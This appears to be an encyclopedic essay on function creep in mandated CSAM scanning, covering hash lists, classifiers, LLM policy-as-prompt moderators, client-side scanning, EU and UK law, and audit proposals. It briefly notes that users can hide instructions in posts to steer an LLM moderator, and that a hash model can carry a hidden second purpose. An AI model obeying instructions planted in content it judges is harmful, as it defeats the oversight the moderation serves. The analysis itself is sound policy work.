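# Function creep in legally mandated content scanning

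## What function creep is and how content scanning works

Function creep is the extension of a system beyond the purpose that lawmakers or operators authorised, without a decision that separately weighs the new purpose. The term comes up often in disputes over content scanning, the automatic checking of what people post, send or store on online services. The best-known target is images and videos of the sexual abuse of children, called child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some laws and official codes order services to scan for CSAM, others recommend it, and others only give services a legal basis to scan voluntarily. The term "scanning mandate" covers all three. Critics expect a scanner that a legislature approved for CSAM to end up searching for other things, while defenders think law and engineering can prevent this. Both positions depend on how scanners work, particularly on which component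 determines what a scanner looks for.

### Creep and open extension

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops remarked that hundreds of publications a year use the term, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute.

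A system's proper activity is whatever it is supposed to do. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of activity and not only the volume. A CSAM scanner that checks twice as many photographs as last year still does the same job, but if it starts checking them for the emblem of a banned party, its job has changed, even if the operator changed only a few entries in a database. The most important word here is "imperceptibly". People regularly put old systems to new uses and often call it innovation. For Koops, creep differs from innovation because those involved do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative, so the discussion it needs does not take place.

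It follows that an extension which a parliament debates on its own merits and then adopts is not function creep. But a vote alone does not rule out function creep. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes a Swedish example in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In the early 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom the state wanted to deport but could not, because of the danger they would face abroad. This group usually numbered between zero and three people a year, and the legislature said it could accept such a departure from normal safeguards only for so few. In the late 1980s, two official inquiries refused to widen the measure. In 2007, the government gave the security service a much broader mandate for preventive surveillance and defended it by citing the old law as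 a precedent. Although this happened in public and by statute, the government presented a new purpose as the continuation of an old one, and Naarttijärvi reasonably counts the result as creep.

So the test for function creep is whether someone with the power to refuse the new purpose considered it afresh. This is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about particular cases.

Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that developers build algorithmic systems for reuse, so creep is how these systems normally operate, and calling it an exception implies a control over them that nobody has. Kornweitz adds that repurposing is not always harmful, citing a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed racial bias in a medical risk-scoring system by using it for something its makers had not intended. Both points are fair, but they concern how common extension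 is and how much harm it does. An extension that somebody openly decided on still differs from one that nobody decided on. Koops relies on this difference in proposing that the people responsible regularly assess what a system does and either justify or limit any change.

### Five directions in which scope can widen

A scanner's scope is what it may look for, how, where, for how long, and with what consequences. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices by fourteen computer security experts, points out that scope can grow through a new algorithm as well as a new topic. Naarttijärvi adds that safeguards can weaken while the official purpose stays the same, a change that attracts less attention. It is useful to distinguish five directions of function creep in scanning mandates.

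- Target: the scanner looks for a new kind of harm. In 2021 the discussion of device scanning in the English-speaking countries was mostly about CSAM images, but as Abelson and colleagues note, the EU had already added terrorism and organised crime.
- Method: the scanner moves from known material (images or videos already confirmed as illegal and listed in a database) to new material, which no database contains, and then to text. The usual reason for scanning text is grooming, an adult's contact with a child in order to abuse the child sexually. There is a real incentive to move in this direction. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021), in *Outside Looking In*, cite a study of reported CSAM images in which 84% appeared in only one report, so a list of known images would have missed most of them.
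- Place: scanning spreads from public posts to private messages, and from there to files on a person's own device, including notes that the owner never meant to send.
- Consequence: a match that once led to a warning or a blocked upload now leads to a closed account or a report to the police, or an authority uses the data for something else. Swedish signals intelligence went this way. When the state began intercepting fibre-optic cables in 2008, the police and the security service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the interception. In 2013 they gained that power, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 lawmakers replaced that condition with a looser rule on how investigators could use the information.
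- Legal force or duration: voluntary scanning becomes compulsory, or a temporary law becomes permanent.

One amendment can make several of these changes at once. Weakening a safeguard also counts as one of them. If a service stops having a person check matches before it reports them, the target stays the same but the consequence of a match widens. None of the five changes is function creep by definition, since a legislature can choose any of them openly.

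### Hashes, classifiers and written policies

The simplest scanners use hashes, which are short codes that an algorithm computes from files. In hash matching, the scanner compares the hash of a user's file with a list of hashes of known material. With an exact (cryptographic) hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so false matches, in which different files have the same code, are extremely rare. The method is also easy to defeat, because saving a picture in another format changes its code.

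Perceptual hashing gives similar-looking images similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, contains a simplified example. The software converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the grid's average and 0 for each that is darker. The hash is these 25 digits read row by row.

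Suppose the code from Ofcom's example is on a list of known material, and users upload two pictures. One is a compressed copy of the listed image with a small logo in the corner, and the other is an unrelated holiday photograph. The codes of the two uploads are invented for illustration.

| Picture | Code | Digits that differ from the listed code |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | – |
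| Altered copy | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11010 | 2 |
| Holiday photograph | 10110 01001 11010 00101 01011 | 10 |

The number of differing digits is the distance between two codes. If the operator tells the system to flag anything at a distance of less than 3, it flags the copy and ignores the holiday photograph. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, give the general rule: the system flags an image X if the list contains some hash d for which

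f(H(X), d) < T,

where H is the hash function, f the distance and T the threshold. A higher T catches more heavily edited copies, and more innocent pictures with them. With T at 11, the scanner in the example would flag the holiday photograph too. Real codes are longer (PDQ, a function that Meta released as open source, produces 256 digits), but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

A perceptual hash compares whole pictures and does not recognise the things in them. As Ofcom explains, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A hash list can therefore find only copies or near-copies of pictures already on it, but the method works the same way whatever the pictures show. Ofcom calls the technique "content agnostic" and describes separate databases for CSAM, terrorist content and intimate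 image abuse, which is sharing, or threatening to share, a person's intimate images without consent. In 2022 no shared database existed for fraudulent advertisements or images promoting illegal drugs, though Ofcom thought one theoretically feasible. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (Chen, Gan and Yu, 2024) lists uses of the same kind of code outside law enforcement and child protection, including copyright protection, song identification and the removal of duplicate files.

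In hash matching, then, the list holds the purpose. Whoever can add entries to it can change what the scanner finds, and the software stays as it was. Outsiders can hardly check the entries, because a hash does not reveal why somebody listed it and the law often forbids possession of the original image. (Some newer hash functions are themselves trained models, and Jain and colleagues showed that a supplier could hide a second purpose inside one.)

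A classifier, by contrast, is a trained model that estimates whether content belongs to a category, including content it has never processed before. Developers train it on examples of the target and examples of harmless content. It then scores each new item, and the system flags the items whose score passes a threshold. Abelson and colleagues considered classifiers the best available way to filter video and usually the best way to filter text. The training examples and the numerical parameters derived from them determine what a classifier detects. To give an ordinary classifier a new target, its operator has to collect and label new examples and train it again, which takes time and money and involves more people than adding an entry to a list.

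Language models remove much of that work. In an approach called policy-as-prompt, the operator writes the rules in ordinary language and gives them to a model together with the post to be judged. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, works this way. According to Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, the approach is attractive because an operator can change the rules by editing a sentence, without retraining anything. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how users can also override the built-in harm categories of Meta's Llama Guard 4 safety model by giving it new names and definitions, as the experimenters did with rules for the social network Bluesky. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model that takes a custom policy as free text. Its developers also wanted it small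 enough for hardware with little computing power, which would make it easier to run such a scanner on a user's device.

A collection of past decisions can also define a scanning system's purpose. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that converts each post into a structured description and retrieves the most similar cases from a library, 16 of them in a test with 40,000 cases. Each retrieved case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts concerning hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which received a new label after a policy change, and adapted it by editing only the library. Its precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, reached 86.8% in the best category. Although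 the test only moved the boundary within one subject, which is easier than taking up a new one, the engineers changed how the system handled contested speech without training a model.

A written policy has one advantage over a hash list or a set of parameters, which is that people can read it if the operator publishes it. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators would rather keep their instructions secret so that users cannot evade them. The policy is also an unreliable guide to what the model does, because models prioritise their developers' instructions over those of the companies that deploy them, and users can hide their own instructions in a post. An auditor who wants to know the scope of such a scanner would have to test its behaviour as well as read its policy.

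### From match to report, on a server and on a device

Most scanning takes place on the service provider's servers. Abelson and colleagues describe the steps in hash matching. The provider chooses a hash function and gives it to an organisation that curates the target material. For CSAM this is a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, which is legally allowed to keep illegal images. The curator computes the hashes, returns the list and updates it from time to time. When users upload files, the server checks them against the list and may send suspected matches to human reviewers. Depending on local law, the provider then reports confirmed matches to the authorities. The steps are much the same with a classifier, except that the curator's collection is used to train a model.

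Human review is optional. Kamara and colleagues observe that when an automated filter blocks content at upload, detection, evaluation and enforcement can happen in one step. Nobody then reviews the item unless the service allows appeals and the user makes one.

Server scanning cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the sender and recipients can decrypt them. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device, before the app encrypts a message or after it decrypts one. The list or model used for scanning arrives with a software update. After a match, the system would probably run a second automatic check on a server, and perhaps then pass the item to a person. Apple proposed the first concrete design in August 2021. It covered only known CSAM, and users could avoid it by not backing up their photos to Apple's cloud storage.

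Scanning on a phone follows almost the same steps as scanning on a server, but it could cover much more, because the software can in principle examine everything on the phone. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy decisions limit such a system to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it beyond still pictures. The available tools are weaker, however, because a phone has less computing power than a data centre and cannot compare patterns across millions of accounts, as spam filters do. A skilled user may also be able to extract the list or the model. The same experts mention a list of some 5,000 words about drugs and guns that Europol, the EU's police agency, used for keyword searches. They expect that such a list would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers if it were used on ordinary people's phones.

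Who learns of a match also matters a great deal. Kamara and colleagues discuss a proposal for WhatsApp in which each phone would store hashes of images that fact-checkers had judged to be misinformation. If an image matched, the phone would warn only the sender and the recipient. Kamara and colleagues accept that this might protect privacy, but object that outsiders could study or manipulate a list stored on users' phones. If the phone also informed the company, they would consider the guarantee of end-to-end encryption broken, even though the hash function, the list and the place of scanning would be the same.

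### Degrees of legal compulsion

The strongest kind of scanning mandate is an order, in which an authority requires a named service to scan, usually with penalties if it does not. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse provided for detection orders, which would require a named service to search for child sexual abuse content. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which requires a service to use, or to develop or source, technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. CSEA is a wider category than CSAM and includes grooming. An order puts pressure on a service, but it also has to state what the service must do, which gives a court something definite to examine.

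A code of practice is formally a recommendation. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator lists measures in a code, and the law treats a service that adopts them as having met its legal duty. A service may choose other measures but must be ready to show that they are good enough, so a cautious company has an obvious reason to follow the code. This matters for function creep because the regulator can add a measure to a code without a new act of parliament. The US EARN IT bill raised a related worry. Its sponsors presented it as a way to establish best practices against CSAM, but Kamara and colleagues recount that many commentators suspected it would discourage companies from offering end-to-end encryption.

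Some laws only require companies to reduce risk. They specify a result, such as less illegal content on the service, and let the company decide how to achieve it. Such a law may never mention scanning, but scanning may be the cheapest way for a company to prove that it has made an effort. No legal text then defines the scanner's scope, so the company can choose and change the target, method and threshold within the limits of privacy law.

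The weakest kind of mandate is a permission, which removes a legal obstacle to scanning but does not require anyone to scan. In 2021, for example, an EU regulation temporarily suspended confidentiality rules that hindered messaging services wanting to scan for child sexual abuse. A service that relies on a permission can stop scanning whenever it likes. When a temporary permission ends, the legislature has to decide what to do next, and by then companies and police forces may depend on the scanning.

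A duty to report is separate from all of these. The federal reporting law requires providers in the United States to report the CSAM they become aware of to NCMEC, but it does not require them to look for it. A US company that scans voluntarily must therefore report the CSAM it finds.

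## The case that scanners cannot be held to one purpose

A scanning mandate limits a scanner's scope by a rule, and people can change even a legally binding rule. Critics of these mandates expect the limit to fail eventually, even if everyone who voted for it was sincere.

1. The hard part of scanning is gaining access to everyone's content. That is where the money, the engineering and the political fight go.
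2. Once the access exists, a new target costs little.
3. The public cannot inspect the hash list or the model, so it cannot tell when the target has changed.
4. Every new harm has real victims, and it looks heartless to refuse them a tool that already exists.
5. Pressure to extend the scanner is therefore constant, and resistance to it is weak.

A scanner could end up searching for things that its first supporters would have rejected, even if the government is honest and each person who asks to extend the scanning has a good reason.

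### The argument of "Bugs in our Pockets"

Abelson and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument, directed at client-side scanning. "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them," they write, and they guess at the order in which new uses would follow. Courts might first require phones to block intimate images shared without consent. Copyright owners might then sue to have allegedly pirated material blocked too. They would not be surprised by pressure to add face recognition, since NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for CSAM reports, also looks for missing children. They call reconfiguring a phone's scanner to report other content a "minimal change", and they think the next terrorist scare would create pressure to do this.

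Bodies other than the legislature that approved the scanner can also extend its use. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues wrote that the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws that let them make technology companies retarget existing scanners. They expect a company to comply eventually wherever it has substantial sales or staff, even if it announces that it will refuse. If they are right, a company that builds a scanner for one democracy has to defend the scanner's limits in every country where it does business.

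There are good reasons to keep a CSAM list secret, but secrecy also makes function creep harder to notice because it would hide an entry that does not belong there. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could add such an entry by deceiving the curator. The attacker alters a genuine abuse image until its perceptual hash also matches another picture, such as a photograph of a political rival. The curator sees an abuse image and lists it, and from then on the scanner flags the rival's photograph as well. Bribing or hacking the curator would be simpler. They point out that when secure systems failed in the past, the cause was often a trusted insider and not the software, as when Edward Snowden, who helped maintain the technical security of the US National Security Agency, leaked its documents.

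Abelson and colleagues' best-known claim is that client-side scanning amounts to "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". In bulk interception, an agency collects a whole population's communications and uses software to pick out the few that interest it. A scanner on every phone likewise examines everyone's content without a warrant or any suspicion of them. Moving the search from a cable to a phone changes little for the person searched, so Abelson and colleagues conclude that a country that prohibits bulk interception must also prohibit bulk scanning on devices.

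An agency that taps a cable can keep what it collects and search it later for something else, whereas a scanner that reports only matches leaves everything else on the phone. This weakens the comparison between them, but it matters less for function creep than it seems to, because whoever retargets the scanner can search the same phones again, including any old photographs still on them.

### The scientists' open letters

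Hundreds of researchers have since repeated the warning in open letters about the EU's proposed child sexual abuse regulation. Scientists writing for Euronews (July 2023) called it "highly likely" that someone would abuse the technology behind the proposal.

The signatories of the September 2025 letter, who came from 34 countries, still objected to function creep after the proposal had been narrowed. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* explains that a draft of 24 July had limited scanning to images and web addresses, whereas earlier drafts had also covered text and audio. TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* quotes their objection that the draft left their worries about "function creep of on-device detection" unanswered. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, quotes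 them in *'Danger to Democracy'* on the risk of "function creep and abuse by less democratic regimes". Their position makes sense if the second premise is true. Removing text from the list of targets withdraws the legal permission to scan it, but the scanner stays on the phone and a later legislature can restore that permission.

The December 2026 letter had 594 signatories on the 1st and more than 650 a day later. Alvy's *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (2026) counts it as the fifth such warning since 2023 and reproduces parts of it in Spanish. In those excerpts, the signatories say that undemocratic governments could use the system to find memes critical of them in real time, and that its functions would probably expand step by step. They also expect the system to inhibit people, particularly teenagers who send each other sexual messages. The Brussels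 Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) quotes their comparison with "installing a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes".

The signatories instead support the European Parliament's position that authorities should scan only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, and never those of a whole service or area. That would remove the argument's first premise, because nobody would build access to everyone's content. Abelson and colleagues make the same distinction between a scanner that ships with every phone and one that investigators install after a court order.

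The letters are stronger evidence for the technical premises than for the political one. Specialists in cryptography and security are well placed to judge how easily an operator could retarget a scanner and whether outsiders would notice. They have no special knowledge of what parliaments and courts will do over the next twenty years, and in the published passages they mostly state that prediction without arguing for it.

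### Which steps evidence can test

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh took predictions like this seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), though people often dismiss them as slippery-slope fallacies. He defines a slippery slope as a case where a first decision, A, makes a later decision, B, materially more likely, and he describes several distinct ways this can happen. Each is a causal claim, so evidence can support it or count against it.

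The first is lower cost. Volokh's example is street cameras. A city that has paid for cameras to deter crime can add face recognition or permanent storage for much less than the whole system would have cost from scratch. Some people who thought the complete system too expensive will now favour the addition. The effect on a vote can be surprising. Suppose that a parliament of 100 members decides first whether to build a CSAM scanner, and some years later whether to add a second target. (The numbers are invented.)

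| Members | Build a CSAM scanner | Add a second target later | Build a scanner for both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 want CSAM scanning only | yes | no | no |
| 30 want both | yes | yes | yes |
| 25 think a new scanner costs too much, but would use an existing one | no | yes | no |
| 20 reject all scanning | no | no | no |
| **Votes in favour** | **55** | **55** | **30** |

A scanner for both purposes would lose by 30 votes to 70 if someone proposed it at the start, but it passes in two steps. The first vote would have failed without the 25 members who wanted only CSAM scanning. If those members consider the final result worse than no scanning, they would have done better to vote against CSAM scanning in the first vote.

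However, both votes in the example were open. If the members properly debated the second target, the outcome is not function creep in Koops's sense. Critics tend to use the term for any extension they fear, and reducing the resources needed can lead to extensions with or without proper debate. A researcher can test the mechanism by comparing the money, staff and parliamentary time used for the first system and for the later additions.

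A second mechanism is a change in attitudes. Volokh argues that many people take a law as a sign that what it allows is acceptable, especially on subjects they have not thought much about. After ten years of CSAM scanning, people may see the scanning of private messages as normal and debate only what to scan for. Surveys before and after a mandate could show whether opinion moves this way. It might also move the other way if a series of false accusations made people hostile to scanning.

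Precedent works because people want to be consistent. Once the state scans for one grave crime, the victims of another can ask why they deserve less, which is the fourth premise in legal form. Governments and judges who rely on a precedent usually cite it, so this mechanism can be traced in documents. In 2007, for example, the Swedish government justified broad preventive surveillance by citing a law made for a handful of people.

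Finally, small changes can escape notice because considering any change takes effort. Volokh observes that people tend to let minor changes pass, even though many of them can add up to one they would have fought. Scanning is unusually exposed to this, since an operator can change a hash list one entry at a time. Researchers could test this argument by checking whether past extensions went through a debate or a routine update.

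Volokh also describes slopes that start from the needs of enforcement, where people easily evade a rule and its supporters ask for a stronger one. Abelson and colleagues describe conditions that could create such a slope, though they do not use the term. If the scanner sits inside one messaging app, motivated offenders will switch to another. A sincere supporter of the first law then has a reason to put the scanner into the phone's operating system, where it could monitor every app. This pressure expands where and how scanning happens, while the target stays the same.

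Because Volokh's definition is comparative, a list of past extensions does not settle the matter. A government might have introduced scanning for terrorist content even if nobody had ever scanned for CSAM. Let p₁ be the probability of the unwanted extension B if the first measure A passes, and p₀ its probability if A fails. Someone who likes A and fears B should then support A only if

benefit of A > (p₁ − p₀) × harm of B.

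Critics and defenders of scanning mandates often agree that B would be harmful but disagree about the difference p₁ − p₀, which history can at least help narrow down. How much harm B would do, and how to weigh that harm against rescuing a child, are moral questions that Volokh's mechanisms do not resolve.

### An objection that does not depend on creep

In *When PETs misbehave* (2023), Ero Balsa and Yan Shvartzshnaider name function creep as one danger of client-side scanning, but they argue that the practice would conflict with privacy even if its scope never widened. They apply the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows as the norms of its context allow. For example, a patient may tell a doctor something that the doctor may not tell an employer. Each norm includes a transmission principle, the condition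 under which information may pass from one party to another.

In liberal societies, the transmission principle for wiretapping is "with a warrant". The police bring evidence to a judge, who decides. Client-side scanning drops that condition for everyone. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider add that information flows even from phones on which the scanner finds nothing, because the authorities can infer from the lack of a report that the owner probably has no listed material.

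This last point is correct but minor. If one user in 10,000 has listed material and the scanner catches half of these users, then when a phone reports no match, the probability that its owner has listed material falls from 0.01% to about 0.005%. The lack of a warrant is the more serious part of the objection.

The objection to warrantless scanning is separate from the argument from function creep because it does not depend on a prediction about how scanners will be used later. Proof that a scanner would search only for CSAM for the next century would fully answer the function creep argument, but not this objection. Someone can also accept warrantless scanning for CSAM because the crime is so grave, and oppose the mandate only because they fear that scanning will expand to other purposes.

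Balsa and Shvartzshnaider call the violation only prima facie. They acknowledge that the theory favours established norms, some of which deserve to be broken, and that a full judgement would also require weighing the interests and values at stake and the purposes of the context. The two objections are connected because, if scanning without a warrant became an established norm, anyone applying the theory would judge the next extension against that norm and find less to object to.

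### What would count against the view

Abelson and colleagues themselves mention two surveillance systems that designers have limited to one purpose. A speed camera detects only vehicles that break the limit at one location. It fits the argument easily because it has no access to everyone's private content. The software that stops scanners and copiers from reproducing banknotes is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it works inside machines that handle all sorts of private documents. It may have stayed limited because it only blocks a copy and doesn't report anyone, or because banknotes are an unusually uniform target. Either explanation would suggest that design matters more than the first two premises imply.

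More cases like this would weaken the view, especially if the temptation to extend the scanner was strong. The best evidence against it would be a scanner with broad access and an easy way to add targets, where victims or police asked for an extension, a legislature or court refused, and the refusal lasted. A scanner that nobody asked to extend is weaker evidence. Apple's abandoned system is not evidence either way about long-term scope, because Apple never launched it.

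Two other findings would each weaken one premise of the argument. If independent auditors with legal access to the original images checked a hash list year after year and found only authorised entries, that would undermine the claim that outsiders cannot know what a scanner searches for. If countries without CSAM scanners adopted scanning for terrorism or piracy as readily as countries with them, p₁ and p₀ would be about equal, and the first scanner would not be the cause of the later scanning.

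Critics also need to say by when they expect a scanner's scope to widen. A prediction that it will widen "eventually" can never be proved wrong, because a scanner that has kept to its purpose for fifteen years might still be put to another use in the sixteenth. Some defenders make claims that are easier to refute. ECLAG (2023), a coalition of child-protection organisations that supports the EU regulation, says that risk assessments, repeated checks and a court order make misuse of detection technology "virtually impossible". A few well-documented cases of misuse under comparable safeguards would refute that. The critics' claim is about a general tendency, so a few cases of restraint would not refute it.

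## The case that scope can be limited, or openly widened

Defenders of scanning mandates answer the prediction of function creep with two arguments. The first is that law, audit and design can keep a scanner to its purpose. The second is that a legislature may widen that purpose if it does so openly. The same organisations often make both arguments, but the second offers little reassurance to someone who wants scanning for CSAM and nothing else, because parliament could still vote to add new targets.

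### A list that outsiders can audit

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes the most detailed argument that the scope of scanning can be limited. Ian Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They stress that the paper is not government policy. They argue that client-side scanning should not be judged in isolation, because online child sexual abuse takes at least seven forms, from teenagers voluntarily exchanging pictures to live-streamed abuse, and each needs a different combination of tools.

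Their main example is grooming on an imaginary encrypted service, where the least certain detection methods have the mildest consequences. A language model on the child's phone recognises a suspicious conversation and warns the child, and nothing leaves the phone unless the child reports it. If the other person sends a known abuse image, the app ends the conversation and automatically passes it to the service's moderators. A nude picture that isn't on a list of known abuse images leads only to a warning. An offender might disable the scanner on his own phone, but the child's phone would still have one.

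Levy and Robinson accept that "mission creep" is a legitimate worry. They imagine a regulator that has duties beyond child safety and uses the CSAM database "legally but covertly" to look for terrorism images. They propose a four-step remedy.

1. The child-protection charities that keep lists of known material agree on a single list.
2. Each charity computes one short code from the whole list and publishes it. One way is a Merkle tree, which hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one code remains. Changing any entry changes that code.
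3. The system ties every search cryptographically to the published code, so that a search against an altered list fails.
4. Auditors look at the images behind the list and confirm that they show child sexual abuse.

A search could require several charities to agree. Human review adds another check, because a moderator who receives a photograph of a politician will see that it is not CSAM. Levy and Robinson find it strange that a few companies omit this review.

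The scheme would make secret changes much harder, though the audit might miss a few bad entries. Levy and Robinson expect auditors to check random samples. If somebody hid 10 improper entries in a list of a million and the auditors examined 10,000, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. The scheme also restrains curators and companies more than legislatures. If a parliament added terrorist images to the list, the auditors would apply the new definition and the check against the published code would pass. A published code can prove that nobody has altered a language model, but it cannot show what the model detects. Levy and Robinson present the scheme as a proof of principle and count both the shared list and the audit techniques as work still to be done.

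The child-protection coalition ECLAG relies more on institutions in its reply to the slippery-slope argument, *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025). As ECLAG describes the EU proposal, a service would scan only after other measures had failed and a court or independent authority had ordered it, and then only for a limited time and in a risky part of the service. A new EU Centre would keep the databases, so neither companies nor national police forces could add entries. These are real constraints, and a critic has to explain how they would fail.

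ECLAG's technical claim that the scanner is "extremely difficult and costly to repurpose" is weaker. ECLAG compares the scanner to a metal detector, which finds only metal. The claim is partly true of a classifier, which needs new training, but not of hash matching, which needs only new entries on a list.

### Blocking without reporting

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which curates one of the main hash lists, wants a narrower kind of scanning in end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) services. Its *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) calls this upload prevention. The app checks each attached file against a list of known CSAM before encrypting it and blocks the upload if it matches. The platform never gains access to the message. The list can be stored on the phone, or the phone can send a protected query to a server that returns only "match"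 or "no match". At least two people review each picture or video before its hash enters the IWF's list, which accepts only material that is criminal under UK law. The IWF's own quality team audits the work, which is a weaker check than an outside audit.

Upload prevention limits the damage that function creep could do because it only blocks files. A government that secretly added political cartoons to the list could stop people from sending them, but the system would not report those people to the police. Senders would also notice if an innocent picture failed to go through, so a wrongful entry would be easier to discover than in a system that reports in secret.

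But this limit might be hard to keep. Levy and Robinson argue that removing content is not enough, since a picture may signal continuing abuse that police and social workers need to stop. Sincere supporters of upload prevention will therefore have a reason to ask for reports later. Volokh's enforcement slope is also a risk, since offenders can switch apps. In May 2026, the IWF and other child-protection groups jointly and publicly asked the UK government to consider "mandatory CSAM detection and blocking on all devices" (IWF, 2026). This would keep the same target but extend scanning from messaging apps to every device.

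### The comparison with spam and virus filters

Supporters point out that people already accept automatic checks on their messages and files. The IWF cites virus scanners, browser warnings about dangerous websites, and the link previews that WhatsApp creates before it encrypts a message. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, writes in *Separating fact from fiction* that people accept virus and phishing protections "because they help keep digital environments safe", and he considers the principle behind CSAM detection "no different". Levy and Robinson add that phones already run models that detect spam and fraud.

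The comparison shows that checking a file before encryption is feasible and does not in itself expose the message, but it leaves out who chooses the filter and who learns of a match.

| Check | Who decides that it runs | What follows a match | Who learns of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus scanner | Usually the owner of the device | The software blocks the file | The owner, sometimes also an employer or the software company |
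| Browser warning | The browser maker, but the user can switch it off | The browser shows a warning | The user |
| Upload prevention, as the IWF proposes it | The government, by law | The app blocks the upload | The sender |
| Known-image check in Levy and Robinson's example | The service, or the law | The app ends the conversation and sends it for review | Moderators and the child, and the police if moderators confirm an offence |

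Link previews are not in the table because they are not filters. The app fetches a web page's title and picture, but it doesn't compare them with a list or block anything.

A spam filter works for its user, who can change the settings or choose another product if it blocks too much. A compulsory CSAM scanner works partly against the phone's owner, so it cannot offer that choice. The IWF says on its policy page that governments "must require" upload prevention. Levy and Robinson reply that all users benefit from not receiving abuse images, and that some fraud and antivirus tools already incriminate the device's owner. That fairly answers the claim that such scanning is unprecedented, but a few existing tools do not show that people would accept one they cannot refuse.

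The comparison to virus filtering is also hard to reconcile with ECLAG's metal detector analogy. If CSAM scanning uses the same technology as virus filtering, it is a general technology applied to one target. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) surveyed research on moderating encrypted services for malware, spam, hate speech, terrorist content and compliance with company policies.

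### The claim of other victims

Some supporters of mandated scanning accept that its scope may widen. They argue that if a tool works against one grave harm, victims of another may fairly ask for it too, and that responding to such requests is a legislature's ordinary work.

Campaigners against intimate image abuse in Britain have openly asked for measures used against child abuse images to cover intimate images too. In November 2024 David Wright, director of the UK Safer Internet Centre, told MPs that such images should be treated online like child abuse and terrorist content, so that providers could block them quickly. Jersey Evening Post's *Treat revenge porn in same way as child abuse content online* reports that his organisation handled 1,600 cases in 2019 and just under 19,000 in 2023, a rise he called "terrifying". In March 2025 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee recommended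 making possession of the images a crime, as it is for child sexual abuse material. The committee thought this was the best way to make internet infrastructure providers block sites that host them, according to LBC's *Tougher laws needed to combat non-consensual intimate images, MPs say* (2025). A coalition of women's organisations wanted the images "treated in the same manner as child abuse images", according to End Violence Against Women's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown*.

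These requests concerned criminal law and the blocking of websites, not the scanning of private messages. They matter here because they publicly used the response to CSAM as the standard for a different harm. They could also fail, as the proposal on possession did in 2025 when the government did not accept it. The Women and Equalities Committee complained in *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025) that the government's response "leaves genuine need unmet".

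Specialists make similar proposals. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (2025), by Stockwell, Wake, Sexton and colleagues, recommends hash matching as a minimum for social media and encrypted platforms. It also proposes a "cross-harms" hub where companies, academics and charities would share methods and signals, and calls on Ofcom to identify organisations with expertise in 15 other kinds of offence, including human trafficking and animal cruelty. The hub would make it easier to apply expertise gained against one harm to others, though it would not itself scan content.

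### What the slippery-slope argument leaves out

Supporters of scanning also think the slippery-slope argument would rule out phone taps and DNA databases. Police can misuse both, and a later parliament can extend them, yet few people would abolish them for that reason. ECLAG adds that governments already use spyware such as Pegasus against opponents, whether or not anyone scans for CSAM. Levy and Robinson note that antivirus companies can often run any code they like on a customer's device.

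The force of this reply depends on how much the scanner adds to powers that already exist. Spyware is a poor substitute for a scanner, since an agency has to infect chosen phones while a scanner would run on all of them. A phone tap normally needs a suspect as well. But the reply rightly asks critics to estimate the added risk. Volokh's condition for supporting a first measure, A, despite the danger of an unwanted extension, B, can be rearranged as

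p₁ − p₀ < benefit of A / harm of B.

Suppose somebody thinks B would do ten times as much harm as CSAM scanning does good. That person should still support the scanning if it raises the probability of B by less than ten percentage points. (The figures are invented.)

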